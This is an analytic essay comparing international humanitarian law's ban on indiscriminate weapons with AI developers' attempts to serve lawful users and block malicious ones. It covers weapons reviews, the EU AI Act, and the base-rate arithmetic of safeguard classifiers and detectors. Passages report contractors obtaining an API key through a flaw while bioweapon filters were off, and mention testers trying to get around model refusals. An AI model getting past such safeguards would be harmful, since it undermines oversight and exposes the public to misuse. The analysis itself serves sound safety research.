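# Can a General-Purpose AI Discriminate Between Users as Lawful Weapons Must Discriminate Between Targets?

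## When the law calls a weapon indiscriminate

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, bans indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that nobody can aim at a military target or whose effects nobody can contain. General-purpose AI models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are not weapons, and the ban does not cover them, but they raise a similar worry. They can do many kinds of task, from translating a letter to finding a flaw in a program, and users reach them through much the same interface. Many of their abilities are dual use, which means they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Developers respond with safeguards, measures that limit what a model will do for a user. For example, they may train the model to refuse certain requests or run a second AI system that screens what people ask.

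Requests for exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, show why this is hard. A security engineer at a hospital may ask a model to write one for a known flaw in the hospital's remote-access system, to find which machines still need fixing. A thief who wants the patients' records may send the same request, word for word. Giving both of them the code gives the thief a way in, but refusing both leaves the engineer without a test the hospital needs, while the thief looks elsewhere.

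The user is the person asking, the purpose is what that person means to do, and the target is the machine the code ends up running against. One can easily give a misleading impression of another. An engineer with excellent credentials may be planning to rob a former employer. A teenager with no credentials may be attacking only an old laptop in the bedroom, and an honest tester can mistype an address and break into a stranger's server.

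Discrimination here means telling apart those whom one may affect or serve from those whom one may not, rather than treating people unfairly. Target discrimination is the ability to direct harm at military objectives and spare civilians. User discrimination is the ability to give a capability to people with lawful purposes and withhold it from others. The law of weapons deals with target discrimination, but a developer who worries about the thief needs user discrimination. Whether the legal test can help that developer depends on its details, some of which lawyers still dispute.

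### Indiscriminate attacks and indiscriminate weapons

The test comes from the principle of distinction. Parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, defines indiscriminate attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting this body of law, restates the definition in its 2005 study of customary law, which arises from states' general practice and binds them whether or not they have signed a treaty.

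The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* (Rule 12) covers three kinds of attack: those not directed at a specific military objective, those using a weapon or tactic that cannot be aimed at one, and those using a weapon or tactic whose effects "cannot be limited as required by international humanitarian law". Rule 11 of the same study bans such attacks. Rule 71, which The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Weapons* quotes, bans the use of weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate".

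An artillery crew that shells a town with an accurate gun, without aiming at any military objective in it, breaks the rule by its own conduct. The rest of the definition concerns equipment and sets a two-part test for weapons. An attacker must be able to aim the weapon at a military objective and keep its effects within legal limits.

Few states dispute the wording. The diplomatic conference adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France cast the vote against, arguing that the paragraph's complexity would hamper a country defending itself from invasion, but later ratified the Protocol without a reservation on the point. The ICRC found no official practice to the contrary and no competing definition. It counts India and the United States, neither a party to the Protocol, among the states whose practice supports the rule.

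The effects limb has weaker support than the direction limb. The ICRC itself says that it rests on a logical argument, that the law should prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can keep within legal limits, and that this argument leaves open what those limits are. State practice partly answers this by pointing to weapons whose effects cannot be controlled in time and space. The mine protocols to the 1980 convention on conventional weapons omit this limb but repeat the rest of the definition. The ICRC is also not quite consistent about whether the limb is part of the ban on indiscriminate weapons. Its commentary on Rule 12 derives the ban from the direction limb alone, while *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, its position paper on weapons that select their own targets, includes both limbs.

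People can also use a lawful weapon indiscriminately. The ICRC (2017) distinguishes weapons that the law bans outright, such as chemical weapons, from those it restricts in certain situations, such as incendiary bombs dropped from aircraft on a military objective among civilians. The standard example of unlawful use is area bombardment, which the ICRC (2020) describes as treating several clearly separate military objectives in a city as a single objective. An attacker can do this with almost any bomb or shell.

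Lawyers judge an attack by its circumstances, either just before it or afterward, but they judge a weapon without reference to any particular attack. The ICRC's standard is that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in "all of the normal or expected circumstances", and states apply a similar standard when they review new weapons, as they are required to. Applied to AI, this distinction means that one criminal's success with a model does not make the model indiscriminate by nature, just as a massacre with rifles does not make the rifle indiscriminate. A critic would have to show that the model was indiscriminate as its developer built and released it.

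### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

If any weapon should fail the test, the hydrogen bomb should, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' principal court, had the chance to say so. In 1994 the General Assembly asked it whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The ICJ answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (July 1996).

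The judges put distinction first among the "cardinal principles" of humanitarian law. States must never make civilians the object of attack, and so must never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". The Court held that these rules apply to weapons of the past, the present and the future, including those newer than the rules themselves. It also observed that if treaty or custom already makes a weapon unlawful in itself, using it in legitimate self-defence does not make it lawful. The user's purpose, which matters so much in the case of the engineer and the thief, does not change the legal status of such a weapon.

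The Court then described nuclear weapons in terms that fit the effects limb almost exactly. It found that nobody can contain their destructive power in space or time, and that their radiation can harm future generations. Even so, the judges concluded only that using such weapons "seems scarcely reconcilable" with the requirements of the law. They said they lacked the basis to conclude with certainty that it would break the law in every circumstance.

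Some states had argued for the "clean" use of small tactical weapons. The Court was not persuaded, since none of them had described the precise circumstances that would justify such use or shown that it would not escalate into something far larger, but it did not feel able to rule out lawful use either. It held, by the President's casting vote after a seven-to-seven split, that the use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to humanitarian law, but that it could not say definitively whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence with a state's survival at stake. Three of the seven judges who voted against this holding, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons exists, so some of the opposition came from judges who thought the answer too weak.

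It is hard to tell whether the Court's doubt was about the law or the facts, and the ICRC's casebook includes this as a question for students. If it was about the facts, the Court did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance because of a possible use, perhaps against warships in mid-ocean, that nobody had fully described. The Court's opinion suggests that one lawful use might be enough to prevent such a finding, if that use is real.

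### Rockets on Zagreb

On 2 and 3 May 1995, forces of the self-proclaimed Republic of Serbian Krajina, in Croatia, fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb on the orders of Milan Martić, killing seven people and injuring 214. When the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) reviewed the charges in its *Rule 61 Decision* (1996), it noted that no formal provision forbade cluster bombs. It convicted Martić in 2007.

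The trial judges examined the engineering of the Orkan, an unguided rocket. The ones that hit Zagreb carried cluster warheads with 288 bomblets each, and each bomblet held 420 steel pellets that could kill at ten metres. The warhead opens 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground, and its bomblets spread over about two hectares. The rocket's maximum range is 50 kilometres. Its error grows with distance, and at full range it may land about 1,000 metres off target in any direction. Martić's crews fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away. A circle with a 1,000-metre radius covers some 314 hectares, so a crew that aimed a rocket at a ministry could expect its bomblets to land somewhere in an area more than 150 times the size of the two hectares they cover.

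Martić's lawyers argued that Zagreb contained military targets, and a report from the Krajina army's main staff named the Ministry of Defence, the Presidential Palace and the airport as targets for the first day. The rockets hit only the airport among these three, and one bomblet landed in a parking lot there. The judges held that the presence of military targets was irrelevant, given the nature of the weapon. They also inferred from the weapon's indiscriminate character that Martić had directed the attack at the civilian population. The Appeals Chamber upheld these findings in 2008.

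The judgment does not settle whether the Orkan is indiscriminate by nature. The ICTY found it incapable of hitting specific targets "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in this specific instance", then in the next sentence called it an indiscriminate weapon without qualification. The quoted phrase combines the weapon's nature with how it was used. The tribunal also described the Orkan's main military purpose as hitting soldiers and armoured vehicles, and firing it from much closer at a tank column in open country would be quite a different case. It seems fairest to read *Martić* as a ruling that this rocket could not discriminate when fired at this city from this range. That is still more than a ruling about one gunner's carelessness, because no amount of care would have helped at 50 kilometres.

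### Mines, microbes and the design of submunitions

Biological weapons can be indiscriminate even when, unlike the Orkan, they are aimed accurately. An attacker can release a pathogen directly over a barracks, which fully satisfies the direction limb, but the soldiers will then infect the town. The ICRC uses biological agents as its example of uncontrollable effects, which it takes from a US Air Force pamphlet. According to the pamphlet, the effects escape the launcher's control after launch and may strike both combatants and civilians.

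Anti-personnel landmines become indiscriminate mainly over time. The soldier who lays one knows where it is and may have chosen the place well. But the victim sets it off, and it stays live after the front has moved on and farmers have returned to the field. States first tried restrictions and precautions, and later, as the ICRC recounts, turned to a full prohibition on anti-personnel mines, in a treaty that binds the states that join it. Many governments evidently did not want to rely on the general rule against indiscriminate weapons alone for a weapon this notorious.

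States did the same with cluster munitions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which they adopted in Dublin in 2008, bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. It also contains one of the clearest examples in law of a weapon's design determining whether it is banned. Article 2(2)(c) excludes a munition from the definition if it meets all five criteria meant to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the danger of unexploded submunitions. It must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

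The criteria match the two limbs fairly closely. The requirement that each submunition can detect and engage a single object addresses the objection about aim. The limits on number and weight rule out weapons that scatter many small bomblets, such as the Orkan warheads used on Zagreb, which each held 288. Self-destruction and self-deactivation limit effects over time, since a submunition that misses its target and then disables itself does not remain a danger to a child who finds it later.

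None of the criteria sets a maximum failure rate, though. A munition qualifies for the exclusion if it was built with the required features, however often those features fail in the field. The same problem would arise if the approach were applied to AI, because a system can have a safeguard that still lets many harmful requests through. The exclusion also only takes a munition outside the treaty's definition, so a commander who fires a qualifying munition into a crowded market has still carried out an unlawful attack.

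### How many weapons are indiscriminate by nature?

There is no agreed list of indiscriminate weapons. The commentary on Rule 71 in the ICRC's study lists weapons that states and others have cited as indiscriminate in some or all contexts, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, landmines, cluster bombs, Scud missiles, Katyusha rockets, and the V-1 and V-2 of the Second World War, but it says there is too little consensus to conclude that all of them violate customary law. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law calls weapons of mass destruction as a class indiscriminate by nature, a conclusion the ICJ did not reach about nuclear weapons. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that teaches this law, says that few weapons are banned under all circumstances.

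The US Department of Defense reads the category narrowly. Its Law of War Manual counts a weapon as inherently indiscriminate only if nobody can use it in accordance with distinction and proportionality (the rule against civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage expected). This covers weapons specifically designed for attacks on civilians and weapons whose use would necessarily cause excessive incidental harm. A weapon with one realistic lawful use is therefore not inherently indiscriminate, however people mostly use it. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2018), in *Weapons*, criticize the Manual for "interesting omissions" from its account of prohibited weapons and for implying that no customary rule bans expanding bullets, although the ICRC's study contains such a rule.

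The two readings can lead to different conclusions about the same weapon. On the Manual's reading, the Orkan is lawful in itself because an army can fire it at armour in the desert. On the ICRC's reading, the first question is its normal or expected use. If the army that owns it plans to bombard cities from the edge of its range, its possible use in the desert may not be enough to make it lawful.

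Most state practice supports the narrow reading. The ICJ observed that states have usually made weapons of mass destruction illegal through specific instruments, each negotiated for its own reasons. States later did the same for mines and cluster munitions. If the general ban had already made these weapons illegal, those treaties would have been largely redundant. Of these cases, *Martić* comes closest to condemning a weapon under the general rule, and even there the judges relied on the range at which it was fired. But the narrow reading also makes the test nearly impossible to fail. A general-purpose AI model has so many innocent uses that it would pass without anyone examining its safeguards. The comparison with weapons can only imply obligations for AI developers if it starts from the ICRC's version, in which expected use counts.

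### Weapons that choose their own targets

The weapons ban already overlaps with AI in one area, autonomous weapons. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone has activated it. Its sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the reading matches a general "target profile". It need not involve AI. By this definition a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, and so is a munition that detects and engages a single target object. Such a munition must have that feature to be excluded from the cluster munitions treaty, but the same feature brings it under the ICRC's concern about autonomous weapons.

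The ICRC's position, published in October 2025 and reissued with an executive summary in March 2026, does not hold that all autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by nature. Militaries have used most of them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and under the supervision of an operator who can call off the strike. Whether a particular system is indiscriminate depends on whether its target profile describes a military objective, the sensor detects what the profile requires, the software or fuse triggers reliably, and the strike lands where it should.

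The argument for a ban concerns opaque systems. A user who cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do cannot direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. An opaque weapon therefore fails both parts of the legal test, and the ICRC compares using one to blind firing. Machine learning adds to the problem when a system's functioning can change after an attack has begun, because the system may then apply force in circumstances the user did not foresee. Swarms of weapons may show emergent behaviour that users can predict only as a range of probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. It concludes that such machine-learning systems "would likely be indiscriminate by nature".

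The word "likely" leaves room for doubt, and so does the ICRC's call for a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would be less urgent if every state already accepted that existing law forbids these weapons. The standard itself can also be questioned, since commanders have always worked with probabilities. An artillery shell, for example, has a known scatter around its aiming point. The argument is much stronger against a system whose behavior is unknown than against one whose spread of outcomes testers have measured.

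The ICRC does not extend the argument to general-purpose models, though they are opaque too. Its paper covers systems that select targets and apply force to them on their own, and expressly excludes even computerised tools that help commanders decide what to attack. The ICRC is concerned with opacity that keeps a known user from knowing the target. When a model receives a request for exploit code, the developer usually cannot see the target either, and also does not know whether the person asking is the engineer or the thief.

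## How weapons reviews treat foreseeable misuse

States are supposed to apply the ban on indiscriminate weapons long before anyone fires one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This assessment is called a weapons review. Reviewers cannot examine every possible use of a weapon, so they consider its normal or expected uses and leave most misuse aside. European rules on AI products also require an assessment before release, but misuse is one of the main things it must cover.

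### The steps of a review

The treaty leaves the procedure to each state. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) offers advice on setting one up, drawing on the six states that had published their procedures by then. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out reviews. The United States and Israel carry out reviews without being parties, and the United States describes its reviews as policy, not a legal duty.

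The duty to review covers weapons that a state builds or buys off the shelf, including older weapons that it is acquiring for the first time. It also covers equipment that doesn't injure anyone by itself. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) lists sighting equipment, laser designators, data links and software that processes target data as examples. A new tactical radio may not need a review, in which case the lawyers record that decision in a "non-review".

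Britain reviews a weapon at three points in its purchase: when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular item, and when the finished equipment enters service. Military lawyers from the navy, army and air force conduct the reviews, and two sign each one. Sweden instead uses a committee, whose members have included weapons researchers, medical officials and an international lawyer from the foreign ministry. McClelland (2003), who reviewed land equipment for the British Army, compares the two approaches in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*. A committee brings together several kinds of expertise, but the more senior its members, the less often it can meet.

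To judge whether a weapon is indiscriminate, the ICRC wants reviewers to consider the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and whether its foreseeable effects can be confined to the target or limited in time and space. Those effects include any danger to civilians after the weapon has served its military purpose. Reviewers also consider failure rates, which the cluster munitions treaty leaves out of its design criteria. Trials and live firing supply some of the evidence. McClelland adds computer simulations of the weapon in battle and its "concept of use", the army's declared plan for how commanders will employ it. A state buying a weapon must check its accuracy and legality itself rather than rely on the manufacturer's claims. The accuracy required depends on the weapon's job, so an artillery shell need not be as precise as a sniper's bullet.

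Once they have the evidence, reviewers first ask whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as with poison and blinding lasers. If none does, they ask whether the weapon's normal or expected use would comply with the general rules, including the ban on unnecessary suffering and the two-part ban on indiscriminate weapons. If no existing rule covers the weapon, the ICRC says they should consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, known as the Martens clause. Buchan disagrees, arguing that state practice supports using the clause only to interpret other rules. Some states, including Britain, also consider how the law is likely to change, to avoid spending years buying a weapon that a treaty then outlaws.

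Reviewers can approve a weapon, reject it, demand changes to its design, or approve it with conditions if it is lawful only in some settings. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist to ensure they use the vehicle only in the conditions where it works well. The ICRC wants armies to write such conditions into the weapon's operating procedures or into their rules of engagement, the orders governing when troops may use force. McClelland is more reserved about using rules of engagement because they vary with each operation, so a reviewer can comment on them but cannot settle them in advance.

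An approved weapon may need another review. The British lawyers review a system again after any change in its use or capability. The ICRC also calls for a new review when new evidence appears about a weapon's performance or effects, even if the weapon has already been bought. Buchan would limit repeat reviews to material changes. Under this standard, a state would not need a new review after making a drone lighter to save fuel, but it would need one after modifying its network-defence software to pursue attackers into their own networks. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, though Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require this.

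### Which misuse counts

The treatment of misuse is based on a passage in the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which the ICRC repeats in its guide. A state need only determine whether a weapon's "normal or expected use" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It does not have to foresee or analyse every possible misuse, because "almost any weapon can be misused in a way that would be prohibited". If a review counted the possibility of a massacre against an accurate rifle, it would have to count a similar possibility against every other weapon, and it could no longer separate precise weapons from imprecise ones.

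Deciding which uses are expected is harder. McClelland writes of the "normal intended use", which suggests looking at what the army says it will do. The ICRC says that legality also depends on how an army can be expected to use the weapon on the battlefield. The stated and expected uses differ when the stated plan is not credible. If the Orkan's owners had called it an anti-tank weapon while training to fire it at cities, the label would not have settled which uses to expect, because the ICRC includes doctrine, tactics and operating procedures in the scope of a review.

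A system can endanger civilians even when it is used as intended. Buchan discusses Where's Daddy?, an AI system that Israel used to track targets to their homes during its war with Hamas. Striking people at home puts their families and neighbours at risk. Buchan thinks the review should warn commanders of this risk and require a careful assessment of civilian harm before each attack.

The difficult case is abuse that everyone can predict but the weapon's owner neither plans nor wants. The ICRC's guidance gives no rate at which abuse counts as expected, and states keep most reviews secret, so outsiders cannot see where reviewers set the threshold in practice. The need for a treaty against landmines suggests that reviews do not handle such abuse well. A careful army could have fenced and mapped its minefields, but *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) notes that armies laid many mines with too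 little thought for civilians or in deliberate disregard of them.

Reviewers can set so much misuse aside partly because they usually know who the users will be. A state reviews a weapon mainly for its own armed forces, which have officers, training and military courts. If a soldier murders someone with a lawful weapon, other rules deal with the soldier. Reviewers do not consider whether a thief might steal a rifle from a barracks. Separate rules on transfers largely govern who should receive exported arms.

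But reviewers must still consider some hostile outsiders. Buchan warns that an enemy may hack an AI weapon, or alter how a school bus looks so that the weapon classifies it as a military transport. Such interference affects whether the weapon can tell targets from civilians in a real war, so it counts as evidence about the weapon's performance.

### When armed forces adopt a general-purpose model

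Article 36 does not apply to a public chatbot as such, because the duty falls on states. Sari and Evans, in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that industry has no obligation to make its products comply with that law. A state must carry out a review when it studies or adopts the model as a weapon, means or method of warfare. According to Buchan, a government can also trigger the duty by scrutinising a privately made weapon for an export licence. Armed forces are interested in these models. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, reports that the US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. According to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, a republished news article, the United States has since used Anthropic's Claude in Iran.

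Whether a use needs a review depends on what the model does. Buchan, following McClelland, defines a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. This definition excludes AI that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. It includes Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used to suggest people and buildings to attack, even though humans made the final decisions. McClelland similarly wrote that a communications system needs a review if it analyses target data and proposes a solution, but not if it merely displays or passes on the data.

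The use of a general-purpose model can cross that line within an afternoon. A staff officer may use it to translate a supply contract, then paste in intelligence reports and ask which of twelve buildings is most likely to be a headquarters. The translation needs no review, but the second task looks much like Gospel's, and under the British rule a change in use calls for a fresh review. Because nobody has bought or modified anything, however, the lawyers aren't alerted through a procurement milestone. The United States may be even less likely to catch the change, because it reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

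Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) proposes a different legal basis for such cases in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law. The article's wording is not limited to weapons, means and methods, or to the period before deployment, so it suits tools that fit no category or that change after deployment. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires reviews, but considers the duty narrower than the one in Article 36 because it concerns only humanitarian law and does not apply while a state is only studying a weapon.

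Even a model that clearly needs a review is hard to examine. Buchan shares the ICRC's concern about opaque systems that keep learning, and warns that if a system's results can't be explained, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". Training data may also be incomplete or biased. Buchan says technical experts must satisfy reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. These experts may have to come from the company that built it. If they cannot satisfy the reviewers, the reviewers may limit the system to defence or stable surroundings, or require constant human control. If no such restriction is enough, the state must not deploy it.

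Testing can partly make up for the lack of explanation in a narrow system, since engineers can run the machine-gun vehicle thousands of times on the terrain where it will operate. But a general-purpose model's inputs are whatever the officers type, so testers cannot be confident that their test inputs resemble future use.

Suppliers also keep replacing their models with new versions. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, borrow a rule from cyber weapons that significant changes should trigger a new review but minor ones that don't alter operational effects should not, though they concede that the boundary is hard to define. They also recommend Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools while operations are being planned, which would give a reviewer a concrete use to examine. Meanwhile, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing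 Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they are doing the testing that lawful use depends on.

### Misuse in European product rules

A company that sells a product to the public cannot give its customers orders, and some of them will use it carelessly or maliciously. Product-safety law takes this into account, and so does the European Union's AI Act (2024). The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended use. For example, a company that sells a tool for ranking job applications has to consider the employer who will let it reject applications that no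 person has read. A weapons reviewer might well leave a comparable abuse to the rules on the user's conduct.

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to depart from, so the Act deals with the most capable ones separately. Their providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society from a model's most advanced capabilities. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice with the details in July 2025. Providers who sign its safety and security chapter must always consider four risks: loss of control over the model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Deliberate misuse is central to all except loss of control.

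For cyber offence, the developer has to assess whether the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by helping people who could not have mounted them before. It works out how such an attack might happen, tests the model's relevant abilities, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Testers must try to draw out those abilities as skilfully as realistic attackers would. Before release, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also needs safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them, and it has to keep monitoring the model after release.

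The code covers only systemic risks, so a single thief who steals one hospital's records may fall below its threshold. That thief matters mainly as one of many, or as an indication of what an organised gang could do with the same help. The Act also excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so a model built only for an army would face only the weapons test.

### One coding model under both tests

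Suppose a company offers the public a coding model that ten million people use each week to write, repair and test software. The model can also write exploits, and an army wants to use it for exploits against the computers that run an enemy's air defences.

The army's lawyers would treat the model as a means of warfare, and some states would regard the exploits themselves as weapons. No treaty bans such software by name, so the lawyers turn to the general rules and ask for trial results. They need to know how often the code runs on machines the operator didn't name and whether the operator can stop it. Suppose exploits confined to one address behave reliably, but self-spreading ones reach civilian networks in a tenth of the trials. The lawyers could approve the model on condition that operators never use it for self-spreading code and that a person checks each target before launch. They would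 review it again if the supplier changed it materially.

None of this requires them to consider the thief who wants the hospital's records. The thief is not in the army, and theft from hospitals is not the army's normal or expected use of the model.

The company's own safety team, if it follows the code of practice, would begin with people like the thief. It would ask whether someone with little skill can break into a realistic test network with the model's help, and how far that person would have got with a search engine and existing tools. The difference is the model's uplift, or what it adds to a person's ability to cause harm. The team would also have testers try to get around the model's refusals, and after release it would look for signs of real attacks. It would continue the inquiry however many engineers used the model lawfully, but those engineers would be a good reason to choose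 safeguards that don't interfere with their work.

The model could therefore pass the army's review and still be too dangerous for the company to release to the public without stronger safeguards.

### When misuse is statistically certain

Suppose one in 10,000 weekly users wants to break into somebody else's computer. Crime is then clearly not the model's normal use, but with ten million weekly users there are about 1,000 would-be intruders a week, and the chance of a week without any is effectively zero. In a weapons review, "expected" use means how an armed force will ordinarily employ the weapon. In statistics, the expected number of misuses is an average, which can be large even when each user is very unlikely to be a criminal.

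A weapon cannot fail the weapons test merely because it is statistically certain that someone will misuse it. An army that issues 200,000 rifles can be nearly sure that somebody will commit a crime with one, and no reviewer rejects rifles for that reason. If that certainty were enough, the commentary's allowance for misuse would cover only weapons that very few people use.

The amount of harm matters more, and so does how much of it the model adds. Of the 1,000 intruders, perhaps 900 would fail even with the model's help and 80 would have succeeded without it, so the model makes the difference for the remaining 20. The company might reasonably accept the risk if those 20 steal holiday photographs, but not if they shut down hospitals.

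Weapons law itself offers a good argument for counting some of this misuse. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider how a weapon's users can be expected to behave, and to look again when new evidence of its effects appears. An army's doctrine shows how its soldiers are likely to behave, while a company that releases a model to the public has records that show some of what its users do. If those records show that people regularly use the model for break-ins, the company cannot call this misuse unforeseeable merely because more of its users are engineers than thieves.

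Article 36 does seem to concern only a state's own forces, and no company commands its customers. But this objection is a much weaker reason for a company to disregard customers whose conduct it can partly observe and whose access it controls.

The company could still release the model if a review counted the misuse. The reviewer of the machine-gun vehicle limited when commanders could use it, rather than rejecting it for performing badly in storms. Similarly, the company might leave ordinary programming open to everyone and attach conditions to requests for working exploits. An army can pass such conditions down its chain of command and punish soldiers who ignore them. A thief will ignore the company's terms of service, so the company has to build its conditions into the model or into the way it grants access.

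## What it means for a model to discriminate between users

A company can attach conditions to exploit requests only if it has a way to tell its customers apart. The two limbs of the weapons test, aim and effects, each suggest a question about that method. For aim, the question is whether the company can serve lawful users while turning others away. For effects, it is whether the capability then stays with the people the company served.

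Refusing everyone would keep the exploit from the thief, but it involves no discrimination at all, and neither does serving everyone.

A developer can also choose its users well and still fail to limit the effects, much as an army can release a pathogen over the barracks it meant to hit and infect the town. An engineer may write an exploit for a lawful test and then lose the laptop that holds it. Access to a model can also spread beyond the people the developer chose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a news article on a risk report published in August 2026 by Anthropic, Claude's developer, describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model, and used it on models outside their assigned work. The gap had been open for several weeks when Anthropic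 learned of it and closed it the same day.

### The system, not the model alone

Both questions concern the deployed system, meaning the model together with its safeguards and the rules on who may use it. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, makes the general case for looking beyond the model. Its main example is phishing. The text of a phishing email can be ordinary, such as a request to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails.

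*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for sexual images of children. But such images are harmful whoever asks for them, so refusing to make them does not require telling users apart.

One model can be used in several systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable has broader blocking classifiers, while Mythos was available by invitation only. A test of the weights could not distinguish the two products, though they treat a stranger who asks for an exploit quite differently.

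Testers also have to cover every route to the model. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms. Even a thorough test of the public service during those months would not have covered the system those people were using.

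### What a block says about the person asking

A system's detection rate, s, is the share of harmful requests that it blocks, and its false positive rate, f, is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. The base rate, b, is the share of all requests that are harmful. A system discriminates only if s is higher than f. A system that blocks every request or none does not discriminate, because s and f are equal, at 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

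Out of N requests, bN are harmful, and the system blocks sbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are legitimate, and the system blocks f(1 − b)N of those. The harmful share of everything it blocks is therefore:

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the system blocks 99% of harmful requests. Ten million requests then include 1,000 harmful ones, of which the system blocks 990 and misses ten. The number of the 9,999,000 harmless requests that it also blocks depends on f.

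| False positive rate | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499,950 | 990 | about 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 990 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 990 | about 50% |

A system that correctly classifies attackers 99% of the time and everyone else 99.9% of the time is therefore wrong in about ten of every eleven blocks. To be right in half its blocks, it needs a false positive rate about as low as the base rate of attackers.

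Security researchers have long known about this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If the software caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one innocent record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would ignore them. Improving detection from 70% to 100% in the one-in-100,000 case only raises the share of real alarms from 58% to 66%.

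*SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial text filter, points out that precision on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples is a poor guide to how many flags will be wrong when harm is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks cases well but gives about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks.

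Nobody outside the companies knows b, and it surely differs between kinds of harm. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that figure counts accounts, not requests, and covers several kinds of violation. The contractor episode provides better evidence for biology. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn in about 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors aren't the public, and Sonnet may have missed something, but the true rate of attempts to build biological weapons could well be far below one in 10,000. If it were one in a million, a system with a 0.1%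 false positive rate would be wrong in about 999 of every 1,000 blocks.

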